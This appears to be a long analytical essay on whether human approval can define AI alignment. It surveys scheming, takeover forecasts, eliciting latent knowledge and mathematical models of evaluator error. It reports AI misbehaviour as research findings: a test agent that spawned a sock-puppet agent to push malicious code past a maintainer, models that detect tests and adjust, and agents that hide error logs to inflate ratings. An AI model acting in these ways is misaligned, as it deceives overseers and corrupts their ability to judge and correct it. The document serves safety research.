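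Cotra's argument is probably weakest in its step from what earns the most reward to what the model learns. Some people had suggested to her that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy for a neural network, so training could produce it even if it earned slightly less reward. She had not heard a version of this that convinced her and thought it risky to rely on training being imperfect in such a convenient way, but neither side could settle the question by argument alone.

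Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a popular plan for making very advanced AI safe could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI agent is secretly pursuing an objective of its own, as Cotra's scheming model does. Under the plan, AI agents do more and more of the safety research, and each generation of agents helps to establish whether the next one can be trusted.

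Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp, because experts reliably agree on whether a proof is correct. Deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they find it hard to specify what makes a picture contain a bus, but they can easily tell whether it does. The problem is with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, or *hard-to-check tasks* for short, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

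Showing that an advanced system is safe involves at least two such tasks. First, because researchers cannot put the system in a position to do serious harm, they have to test something else, such as its honesty in an experiment, and judge how much they can infer from the result about the behaviour they care about. Second, they have to combine many results that may share the same weakness. Suppose ten papers all find that a system is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but about one in ten if they all depend on one assumption that has a one in ten chance of being false. Even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly, a reader who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident.

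Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research done by AI agents, because training on human feedback tends to remove only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make errors that would not occur to a person. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Reviewers may also have so much of this research to check that they hurry.

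This is still mostly a conceptual argument. Bowkis and colleagues point to misleading work by current models, especially on harder tasks, but acknowledge that many of those errors are fairly easy to catch. They conclude that a safety assessment could look compelling and be wrong without anyone noticing. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's but also harder to rebut, since good evidence that a model has no hidden aims would undermine Cotra's story but barely weaken their argument.

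Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, warned at lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By Field's account, he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid, since it gives a system an incentive to score well and does not teach it to want to help people. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano explaining that "high risk" meant something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible.

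One of Christiano's examples shows an AI system trying to influence a person's judgement. In a test by the AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. The software's maintainer was an obstacle, and according to Field, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and helped argue that the malicious request was reasonable. The maintainer was in the position of an evaluator, deciding whether to accept the code, and the second agent tried to sway that decision without improving the code.

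Christiano's forecast depends heavily on how fast he expects AI to improve, so it is not independent evidence that approval fails. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same month, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano also expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. On that view, developers can hold off evaluators' errors for a while, and the danger is that they will run out of time.

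### Checking and producing

If judging work is much easier than producing it, as Leike and colleagues assumed, evaluators may still be able to judge the work of a system far more capable than they are.

Yudkowsky denied that this would help where it mattered most. He argued in the MIRI essay that people could not check any output powerful enough to prevent a disaster. Christiano replied in 2022 that this did not fit ordinary experience of research and development, where he thought checking work was far easier than producing it in almost every field. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued later that year that such impressions come from problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is easier to check a password than to guess it, for example. As a counterexample, he pointed out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary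 program will ever stop.

Wentworth's example refutes the idea that checking work is always easier than producing it, but it does not show that Christiano was wrong about research. It also suggests that the dispute depends on whether the producer has a reason to make the work easy to check. A programmer who wants others to see that a program stops can write one where this is obvious. Checking becomes difficult when the programmer had no reason to make the program clear, or had a reason to make it obscure. Approval-based training rewards work that looks right to the evaluator, which may still be hard to check.

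The Riemann hypothesis has since become an extreme case in Christiano's favour, because a proof took 167 years to find and about a day to check. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody could have read it carefully in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

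This works because the checker applies fixed rules, so a well-written argument has no effect on it. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and not a weaker claim that resembles it, that the proof brings in no extra assumptions, and that the checking software is sound. These jobs take far less work than reading 17 million lines, and different people can do them independently. Once they are done, the checker settles whether the statement follows from the accepted axioms, which is what mathematicians wanted to know.

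Mathematics is less reassuring without a checker. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make. Safety assessments are even further from the Riemann case, because nobody knows how to write "this system will do what people want" as a statement for a computer to prove. Großmann adds that even when a property is specified exactly, checking that a network has it on every possible input can be computationally infeasible. This is a worst-case result, and particular systems may be easier to check.

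Evaluators may also be able to improve along with the systems they judge. Christiano discussed this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment. Christiano named inadequate evaluations as one of the two most important ways supervision could fail, and he proposed having AI supervisors help people evaluate. The supervisor would be part of the same model as the system making the plans, and both would see the same data. Alfour doubted that a supervisor could learn to judge plans more complex and dangerous than any in its training. Christiano asked why the planner could handle such plans if the supervisor could not.

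The argument that greater capability leaves the supervisor outmatched is weaker if the supervisor shares a network with the planner. But sharing a network is not enough if the supervisor fails to use what the planner has learned. Christiano said his own work focused on that case, where the planner has implicitly learned something about a plan's consequences that the supervisor's answers do not reflect.

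### Refusing what nobody understands

An overseer could also reject everything he does not understand. He would then reject the particle accelerator in Christiano's 80,000 Hours interview, because nobody can follow its physics, and anything else that depends on reasoning beyond his own. Such reasoning may be a large part of why people wanted the system. Yudkowsky wrote in the MIRI essay that a system whose actions people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

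Refusing is also harder when others accept. Christiano said in the same interview that nobody can risk taking AI slowly, because others are not. If one laboratory rejects the accelerator, a rival may build it. He guessed that without competition the problem would be perhaps a third as large, but would not disappear, since people would still want to become richer sooner.

Even if the overseer accepted these drawbacks, rejecting whatever he knows he does not understand would not fully protect him, because a persuasive output may convince him that he understands it when he does not. If evaluators mark down whatever confuses them, training will favour explanations that feel clear, and a neat but false account of the physics may feel clearer than the true one. The overseer would need a way to test his own understanding. For example, he might predict how the beam would respond to a change in one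 of the magnets and check his prediction against a simulation.

### Mistakes that surface later

If the overseer can neither follow the design nor bring himself to reject it, he can build a small version and see whether it works. People correct many errors of judgement this way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. The idea had little evidence behind it, but physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are comparatively easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

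People can correct a mistake only if it has some visible effect while they can still act on it. An accelerator built on bad physics fails to produce a beam, and its builders lose their money. A mistaken safety assessment may have no visible effect until a company deploys the system. If that system is dangerous enough, people will discover the mistake too late to act on it.

The loss of control can also be gradual. In the 2021 AXRP interview with Filan, Christiano imagined a world that has handed most of its intellectual work to AI systems and begins to suspect that things are going badly. People might have no comparably efficient alternative, and they might not be sure that anything was wrong. Christiano compared them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions never seem to lead to anything, and who cannot find out whom to hold responsible. By the time people were sure, the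 AI systems might control any means of taking the work back.

Even when people catch a system's mistake in time, correcting it can teach the system the wrong lesson. Cotra thought that if Magma stopped Alex from seizing control and gave it a large negative reward, Alex would probably become more patient and its later behaviour harder to read. OpenAI instead fixed the grasping task by giving evaluators a better view, but developers can do this only when they know what their evaluators are failing to see.

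When he spoke to Alfour in 2022, Christiano was fairly hopeful about finding such problems early. He thought researchers could almost certainly reproduce reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies worked. He also expected warning signs, such as failed takeover attempts, that would persuade the leading companies to slow down. Alfour thought a system would wait to attempt a takeover until it had enough power to succeed.

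Christiano described one way the laboratory work could mislead. If developers use human evaluators to train away dangerous behaviour, the training may work on every system up to about human level and fail only on more capable ones, so all the tests that people could safely run would give good results. By November 2026 he also had doubts about the tests themselves. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his remark that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

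## Definitions that appeal to a better-informed overseer

One way to repair an approval-based definition is to use *idealised approval*, the approval an overseer would give if he had more time, knowledge or help. Under this definition, a system that fools the overseer still counts as misaligned, because he would have objected if he had known more.

This repair works only if the better-informed overseer would correctly judge the outputs that the ordinary one misjudges. To use it in training, developers also need a way to find out what the better-informed overseer would decide. And somebody has to decide what counts as better informed, which may take the same good judgement the overseer was supposed to provide.

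### More time to think

Christiano's formula for the approval-directed agent already idealises the overseer, since V(a) depends on the overseer's opinion "upon reflection". In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that a formal version would have to define both the overseer and the reflection. A goal-directed agent's utility function, U, could also depend on reflection, but the overseer would then have to judge whole futures. He might first have to learn more than humanity yet knows and become a radically different and wiser person. To judge an action, by contrast, Christiano thought the overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, "and nothing more".

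The client could think about a plastered wall for a year without learning that the cable behind it is nicked. Reflection corrects hasty or bad reasoning but doesn't supply missing facts, so V(a) is right about hidden faults only if the imagined overseer also gets evidence, such as the electrician's test results.

Persuasion is harder to deal with. If the client starts reflecting after reading the contractor's note about flickering lights, he may reason carefully from a false premise. The definition could have him start without the note, but the contractor may also have told him useful things about the building. Whoever writes the definition then has to decide which of the contractor's statements to keep, which is part of the overseer's job.

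In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano worried that an overseer's priorities might change if he thought for a very long time or discovered that he was in a thought experiment. The overseer might come to care less about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation, which would make him a poor judge of an AI's actions. Christiano therefore proposed asking only for what a person would conclude after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, and moving to stronger overseers later, in small steps.

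An overseer who reflects in small steps can still end up somewhere bad. In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano discussed a similar risk for societies as they work out what they want over time. People who go down a bad path end up, by construction, happy with where they are, and no outsider can make them try again. He said that if a world with AI and a world without it came to different views about what is good, he would not know which was right, and both would scare him. The overseer's satisfaction at the end of reflection is therefore weak evidence that the reflection went well.

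Developers can find out what someone would conclude after a few hours' thought by paying them to think for that long. Christiano's preferred approach was to have people actually reflect, with help from existing AI systems, and to train a model on their conclusions. This limits reflection to perhaps a week per decision, and he called it a big open question whether a week would leave people well enough informed. A model could also predict what someone would conclude after ten years of thought, but checking the prediction would take ten years.

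### A person with many copies

The overseer could have more help instead of more time. On AXRP in 2021, the researcher Beth Barnes described one model of a good answer as what a person would say with more thought and resources. Christiano's version of this idea is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person receives a question and can ask copies of himself smaller questions. Each copy can do the same, so the consultation forms a tree.

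*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system.

- **Which design is better?** The person at the top asks which design is more useful, what each will cost and what could go wrong.
- **What will each design cost?** The copy who gets this question asks about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.
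- **What will construction cost?** The next copy asks for a comparable project elsewhere and how the new one differs from it.
- **What did the comparable project cost?** The last copy looks up the figure.

The person at the top receives the answers and weighs usefulness against cost. Christiano and colleagues want a person involved because this last step involves a value judgement.

Nobody can run a large tree of this kind. If each person spends a day on a question and asks ten others, a tree with ten levels takes more than a billion days of work, or about three million years. A tree with no bottom level also has a logical problem, because its definition may have more than one solution. One solution might be an answer so persuasive that everyone who reads it passes it up the tree unchanged.

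*Iterated amplification* is a way to approximate the tree by training.

1. A person answers questions with help from several copies of the current model. Christiano and colleagues call this combination Amplify(X), where X is the model.
2. Developers train X to predict the combination's answers, so that one copy can do alone what the person and several copies did together.
3. The person answers harder questions with help from the improved X, and the cycle repeats.

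One of the paper's five test problems is like repeating the same shuffle on a pack of 64 cards and asking where a given card ends up. To follow a card through five shuffles, the person asks X where it will be after two. If the answer is position 9, he asks where a card in position 9 will be after two more. If that answer is position 40, he looks up where one shuffle sends position 40. Once X has learned two and three shuffles, he can use it to handle four to seven, and once X has learned those, he can handle eight to fifteen.

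The method solved all five problems without anyone supplying the correct answers. Depending on the problem, it needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and every problem had a known way of splitting it up. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't test whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

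They argue that people probably can. Splitting up a task need not be efficient, since a group that does only 10% better than one copy still gives that copy something to learn from. Organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, and copies trained only to answer the question should not have these problems.

Whether HCH would correctly judge an output that one person can't check depends on how far the output can be split into pieces that one person can check. A tree of people could check a long calculation in the particle accelerator's design, but it might do worse if the design rests on a new idea that makes sense only as a whole. The copies also share the original person's false beliefs. If he thinks flickering lights are harmless, so does every copy he consults, so adding copies doesn't make the answer more reliable.

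Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that HCH's alignment depends heavily on who is in the tree and how they behave. The definition therefore assumes someone who asks sensible questions, weighs the answers well and notices bad ones. This requires less than judging the whole output, but it still requires a good deal of judgement.

Hubinger also shows that it matters whether the model imitates the assisted person or seeks their approval. With unlimited data, computation and training time, a model that imitates Amplify(X) ends up copying HCH, a tree made entirely of people. A model that maximises Amplify(X)'s approval ends up in a different tree, where each person gets advice from models trained to win approval. Those models could offer good ideas that no person would have had, but also bad ideas that sound convincing. If the bad ideas take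 years to fail, the method may look better than it is.

Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use the approval version, in which the amplified person gives the model a reward to maximise. Hubinger mentions a way to recover HCH in that case. The person works out what he would have done before seeing the model's answer, then scores the answer by how closely it matches. This protects him from persuasion, but he can no longer reward an answer for being better than his own.

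### Everything the AI knows

If the overseer needs to know what the AI system knows, the most direct fix is to have the system tell him. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment about a building called the SmartVault to explain why this is difficult.

The SmartVault protects a diamond, and an AI system operates its complicated security machinery. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage people would like. People cannot follow most of these sequences, but they can see whether the footage ends with the diamond on its pedestal.

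Suppose an AI is guarding a diamond and people judge its plans by camera footage. One plan stops a thief, while another ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or the camera showing a false picture. The footage looks the same either way, so people approve of both. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too.

The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a *reporter*, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. If people ask whether the diamond is still there and the reporter truthfully answers "no", they can reject the plan without understanding it.

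Developers have to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. They could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger system takes over. The report describes two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* turns what the predictor has computed into an answer. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

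| Is the diamond still there? | Human label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Theft that a careless labeller missed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tampering that no person could detect | None | No | Yes |

If the labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator both get perfect scores in training. When a labeller makes a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the direct translator is penalised for the correct answer. The two reporters give different answers about undetectable tampering, for which developers have no reliable labels.

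Christiano and colleagues then consider improving the labels by having AI assistants teach people more about the world, using methods such as iterated amplification or debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides. They conclude that this would not solve the problem in the worst case, even if the methods worked as well as anyone could hope. Training may give the predictor knowledge that assistants could turn into human understanding only with much more computation. For example, a network can learn to predict how proteins fold, but explaining why may take a network that uses far more computation. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person the assistants had managed to produce, and still miss an attack that exploited a fact about transistors this person did not understand.

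This test is demanding because a method fails if anyone can describe a plausible case that defeats it, and the method may use only slightly more computation than training the system without it. The report acknowledges that answering honestly might be the most natural behavior for a reporter to learn, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene.

If developers could get the direct translator, a definition based on what the overseer would approve of if he knew everything the AI knows would count the fake diamond as a failure. It would still accept a plan with a flaw that the AI had missed. Christiano's intent-based definition would treat such a flaw as an honest mistake. The overseer also has limited memory and time, so he can hear only some of what the AI knows. Somebody has to choose those facts, and a selection of true facts can mislead him. The hope in *Eliciting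 Latent Knowledge* is that a few plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, would be enough.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI system considers most probable. One theorem shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. Another shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, provided that training is based only on behaviour and does not favour some equally capable systems over others.

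The theorem about perfect feedback rules out a guarantee that a system will be honest, but it doesn't establish how likely honesty is. Some feature of neural networks could make honest systems more likely, or developers could use information about a system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

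Some evidence suggests that models contain knowledge that is missing from their outputs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which probes, simple programs that read a network's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. Researchers had to know the correct answers themselves to tell whether a probe had succeeded. A probe that works on those questions might track the truth or what an informed person would believe, and the two differ on the questions that matter most.

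*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it which quality applies, and then asking it to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. Since no ideal evaluator took part in the training, the model has to extrapolate from worse ones. If those evaluators all shared a blind spot, the model's extrapolation might have it too.

Researchers also lack good ways to test such methods. A 2026 Anthropic post lists eliciting a model's knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception that have public benchmarks. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) tries to supply a better test by training models to find security flaws in code but withhold them when they think the overseer does not know the answer. The strongest of these models resisted attempts to extract its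 knowledge much better than earlier test models did, and it kept its advantage over the overseer. An extraction method that worked on it would be promising, although a model that learned to withhold answers in another way might respond differently.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved towards explaining how networks work. Its *ELK prize results* show why simpler fixes were disappointing. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator was expected to ignore most of that state. But a human simulator could vary its answers without becoming more honest, by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the footage and then describing it.

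In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was going back to lead the organisation. ARC plans to find explanations of how a network produces its behaviour, use them to predict what it will do in new situations, and train the network against any bad behaviour predicted. An explanation might show, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan assumes that every such behaviour has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely, and that finding one is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

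David Matolcsi, who spent a little over a year at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of its programme. A post on ARC's blog calls the conceptual progress of 2025 the fastest its author had seen there since 2022. ARC has also launched a contest to improve its methods for predicting the behaviour of networks with random weights. These networks are much simpler than a trained language model with an incentive to hide something.

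### Better verdicts, and fewer of them

In 10,000 hours, evaluators could make 200,000 three-minute judgements or 250 judgements that each took a working week. Spending a week on each of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train Ouyang and colleagues' reward model would have taken one person about 660 years. Developers could not get even one verdict from a full HCH tree, or from an overseer who knew everything a powerful AI system knew, however much they spent. As the imagined overseer improves, his approval generally becomes a better definition of alignment but harder to obtain for training. Eventually developers can only predict his approval and have no way to check their predictions.

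The trade-off has exceptions. Very long reflection could make the definition worse if it changes what the overseer cares about. Some help is easy to provide, such as the better view that OpenAI gave its robot's evaluators.

Defenders of idealised approval can reply that a standard is useful even when nobody can apply it to every case. Researchers know that a human simulator would be a failure, although they have no reliable test for one. A definition based on actual ratings would count the simulator as a success and give researchers no reason to look for anything better.

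Defenders can also answer the charge of circularity by arguing that choosing a better judge is often easier than judging the work oneself. A client who cannot test a circuit can still know that an electrician can. This reply is convincing when the electrician has a record of finding faults that were later confirmed, but less convincing for work that nobody has ever been able to check, because no judge has such a record for that work.

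A practical compromise is to train on quick judgements and examine a random sample of outputs slowly. The electrician could spend a day in a few of the client's hundred flats, without the contractor knowing in advance which ones. Her findings would show how often the client's approval is mistaken, and the contractor would have a reason to do sound work in all of them.

Sampling is much weaker against rare disasters. If one output in a thousand is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that 250 week-long reviews will include no dangerous outputs. If one is reviewed, the review helps only if the reviewer can see what is wrong with it within a week.

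## Mathematical models of rewarding approval

The client with a hundred rewired flats approved 15 faulty ones and rejected eight sound ones, so he approved seven more flats than were actually sound. The same calculation applies to any evaluator who gives yes-or-no verdicts on outputs that are either right or wrong.

Let A be the policy's accuracy, F the evaluator's false positive rate and N the false negative rate. The evaluator approves right outputs at the rate 1 − N and wrong ones at the rate F, so

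approval = A(1 − N) + (1 − A)F.

Subtracting A from both sides gives

approval − A = (1 − A)F − A·N.

Since F is at most 1 and N is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − A. A system that is right 95% of the time can look at most five percentage points better than it is, while one that is right 20% of the time can look up to 80 points better. The formula counts all errors equally, so the errors behind a five-point gap could still include the most dangerous outputs.

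Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this identity to study AI judges. A small Qwen3 model answered 1,319 grade-school maths questions with its step-by-step reasoning suppressed, and the same model then judged the answers without an answer key. At the start, A was 0.209, F was 0.651 and N was 0.036, so

approval = 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.

The judge approved about 72% of the answers, but only 21% were right. The gap was 50.7 percentage points, out of a possible 79.1.

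A policy trained on these verdicts learns from the answers the judge approves, so the share of approved answers that are right matters. Here that share is 0.201 / 0.716, or about 28%. The table varies F and keeps A and N at the same values.

| False positive rate | Answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 46% |
| 0.651 | 72% | 28% |
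| 0.9 | 91% | 22% |
| 0.964 | 96% | 21% |

In the last row, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so an approved answer is no more likely to be right than one picked at random.

The identity requires a standard of rightness separate from the evaluator's verdict. Defining alignment as actual approval leaves no such standard, so the gap does not exist under that definition. If alignment is defined as idealised approval instead, A is the share of outputs that the better-informed overseer would approve.

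### Training on faulty verdicts

The identity describes a policy at one moment and doesn't predict what training will do to it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training as a kind of natural selection, in which answers that earn more than the average reward become more common. The outcome depends on

J = (1 − N) − F,

the rate at which the evaluator accepts right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, then

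rate of change of p = −k · J · p²(1 − p)²,

where *k* is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and the noise in the verdicts. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and a noisier evaluator only makes this slower. At zero, training achieves nothing. Below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs, added artificial errors to the verdicts, and found the turning point where the model predicts it.

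*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for errors. The trained model's best average score on unit tests was 0.89 when the verifier's false positive and false negative rates were both 5%, 0.85 when both were 40%, and 0.78 when both were 50%, which makes the verdict random.

Zhou's judge starts with a J of 0.964 − 0.651 = 0.313, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that accuracy will climb to 100%. In Zhou's training experiments, however, accuracy stayed flat and F rose. The equation assumes that F stays fixed, although Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift during training. One reason they drift is that some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

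Suppose 63% of the wrong answers are convincing ones that the judge accepts 98% of the time, and it accepts the other 37% only 9% of the time. Its average acceptance rate for wrong answers is still 0.651. Let each round of training multiply the share of each kind of answer by the judge's rate of accepting it, then rescale the shares to add up to one. The unconvincing answers almost vanish within two rounds, and accuracy rises from 21% to about 29%, so a developer who stopped there would report an improvement. Nearly all the remaining answers are either right, and accepted 96.4% of the time, or convincing but wrong, and accepted 98% of the time. With further training, accuracy falls to about 26% after ten rounds and 7% after a hundred. J starts well above zero and becomes negative, though the judge has not changed.

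A wrong answer can also slow a model's improvement without outscoring the right one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a model that starts out more likely to give a certain wrong answer than the best one. If the wrong answer scores above the model's average but below the best answer, training can stall near it, though the model never learns to exploit the score.

### An evaluator who answers first

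Zhou proves that an evaluator has a limited false positive rate if it works out its own answer before using the policy's answer, and accepts the policy's answer only when the two match exactly.

1. Suppose the policy's answer is wrong.
2. The evaluator accepts it only if their own answer is the same.
3. Their own answer is then wrong too.
4. So the evaluator accepts wrong answers no more often than they get those questions wrong themselves.

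In symbols, F ≤ 1 − S, where S is the evaluator's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solves about 93% of the problems when it works alone, so the ceiling on F is about 7%. When the judge only scores the answers it is shown, it accepts 65%.

Independence matters because S comes from the evaluator working alone. An evaluator who sees the policy's answer first may be swayed by it and make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Zhou uses F to test for this influence. If an evaluator who follows the matching rule has an F above 1 − S, the policy's answer must have influenced theirs.

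The ceiling is often too pessimistic because two solvers can give different wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so F equals the evaluator's error rate exactly.

The guarantee is weak for an outmatched evaluator. Someone who can solve 10% of the problems has a ceiling of 90%. They will also reject every right answer they would not have found themselves, much as Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, gives up the winning chess move that Hugh would call a blunder. The proof also applies only to answers that either match or don't, whereas two good safety assessments of the same system could differ on almost every page.

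### A panel with a shared sense of plausibility

Developers might hope that several judges would catch what one judge misses. Zhou's other result gives conditions under which they won't. It makes four assumptions:

- Each wrong answer has some level of plausibility, *s*, which all the judges respond to.
- Greater plausibility never makes a judge less likely to accept.
- Once *s* is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent of one another.
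- An extra vote to accept never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection, and the panel accepts whatever all its members accept.

Majority voting and unanimity rules both satisfy the last condition. Suppose each judge has a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts when it is no greater than their chance of accepting at that level of plausibility. Raising *s* can then turn rejections into acceptances but never the reverse, so the panel is at least as likely to accept as before. Because the panel accepts whenever all its members do, its chance of accepting is at least the product of theirs, so if every judge is almost certain to accept a wrong answer, the panel is too. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible therefore raises the error rate or leaves it unchanged under every such voting rule.

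Suppose half of all wrong answers are plausible, and three judges each accept 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but the true figure is 36.5%. A majority vote accepts 50% of wrong answers, the same as a single judge.

Adding judges would not help the majority. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, the majority's chance of being wrong approaches the chance of drawing a case that a typical member is more likely to get wrong than right. In the example, that chance is still 50%. If shared influences add noise but never push the members' accuracy below chance, the majority converges on the truth as the panel grows.

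Requiring unanimity is stricter, but it also rejects more right answers. If fifty independent judges each accept a convincing wrong answer 98% of the time, they all accept it only 36% of the time. If each accepts a right answer 96.4% of the time, they all accept it just 16% of the time.

*Odds Law* also gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. If *n* judges have an average correlation of γ, their vote share is about as steady as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand judges are equivalent to no more than about ten independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which by this formula makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent.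 Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The solution is to include a panel member whose rejections do not depend on how plausible an answer looks. One judge who solves the problem independently and can veto the answer can do more than many judges who assess its plausibility.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far, the evaluator has seen the whole output. But an AI agent that works on a computer may take thousands of steps, and the evaluator may see only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened from what they saw, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then learns how good the work looks to the evaluator.

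For any policy, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

Let P be a policy with the highest apparent value and Q one with the highest true value, and suppose neither is best by the other measure. P looks better than Q but is worth less. The overestimate minus the underestimate must therefore be larger for P. So the evaluator must overestimate P more than Q, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate P less than Q, which they call *overjustification*, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

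In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5, or 5 + *r* if the agent suppressed the error message. The log of a hidden failure shows only that the drivers installed correctly, which is also what it shows if the agent stopped there. The evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability *h*, and so rates this log at

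h(−4 − r) + (1 − h)(1) = 1 − h(5 + r).

An openly logged failure gets −4. Hiding the error therefore earns a better rating whenever h is below 5 / (5 + r). Suppose r is 5, which makes the threshold 50%, and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| Policy | True value | Rating if h is 20% | Rating if h is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |
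| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −5 |

The suspicious evaluator trains the agent to log the errors that the trusting one trains it to hide, but suspicion can also lead the agent to choose a worse action. If CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1. The suspicious evaluator still rates the resulting log at −5, because it might conceal a failure, and rates trying CUDA with open logging at its true value of −1. To look honest, the agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail.

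Lang and colleagues also consider developers who know exactly what evaluators see and what they would conclude from it. These developers could recover the true reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, provided that no other change to the reward would leave all the ratings the same. The CUDA example doesn't meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that absurdly favoured switching them off would fit the ratings equally well.

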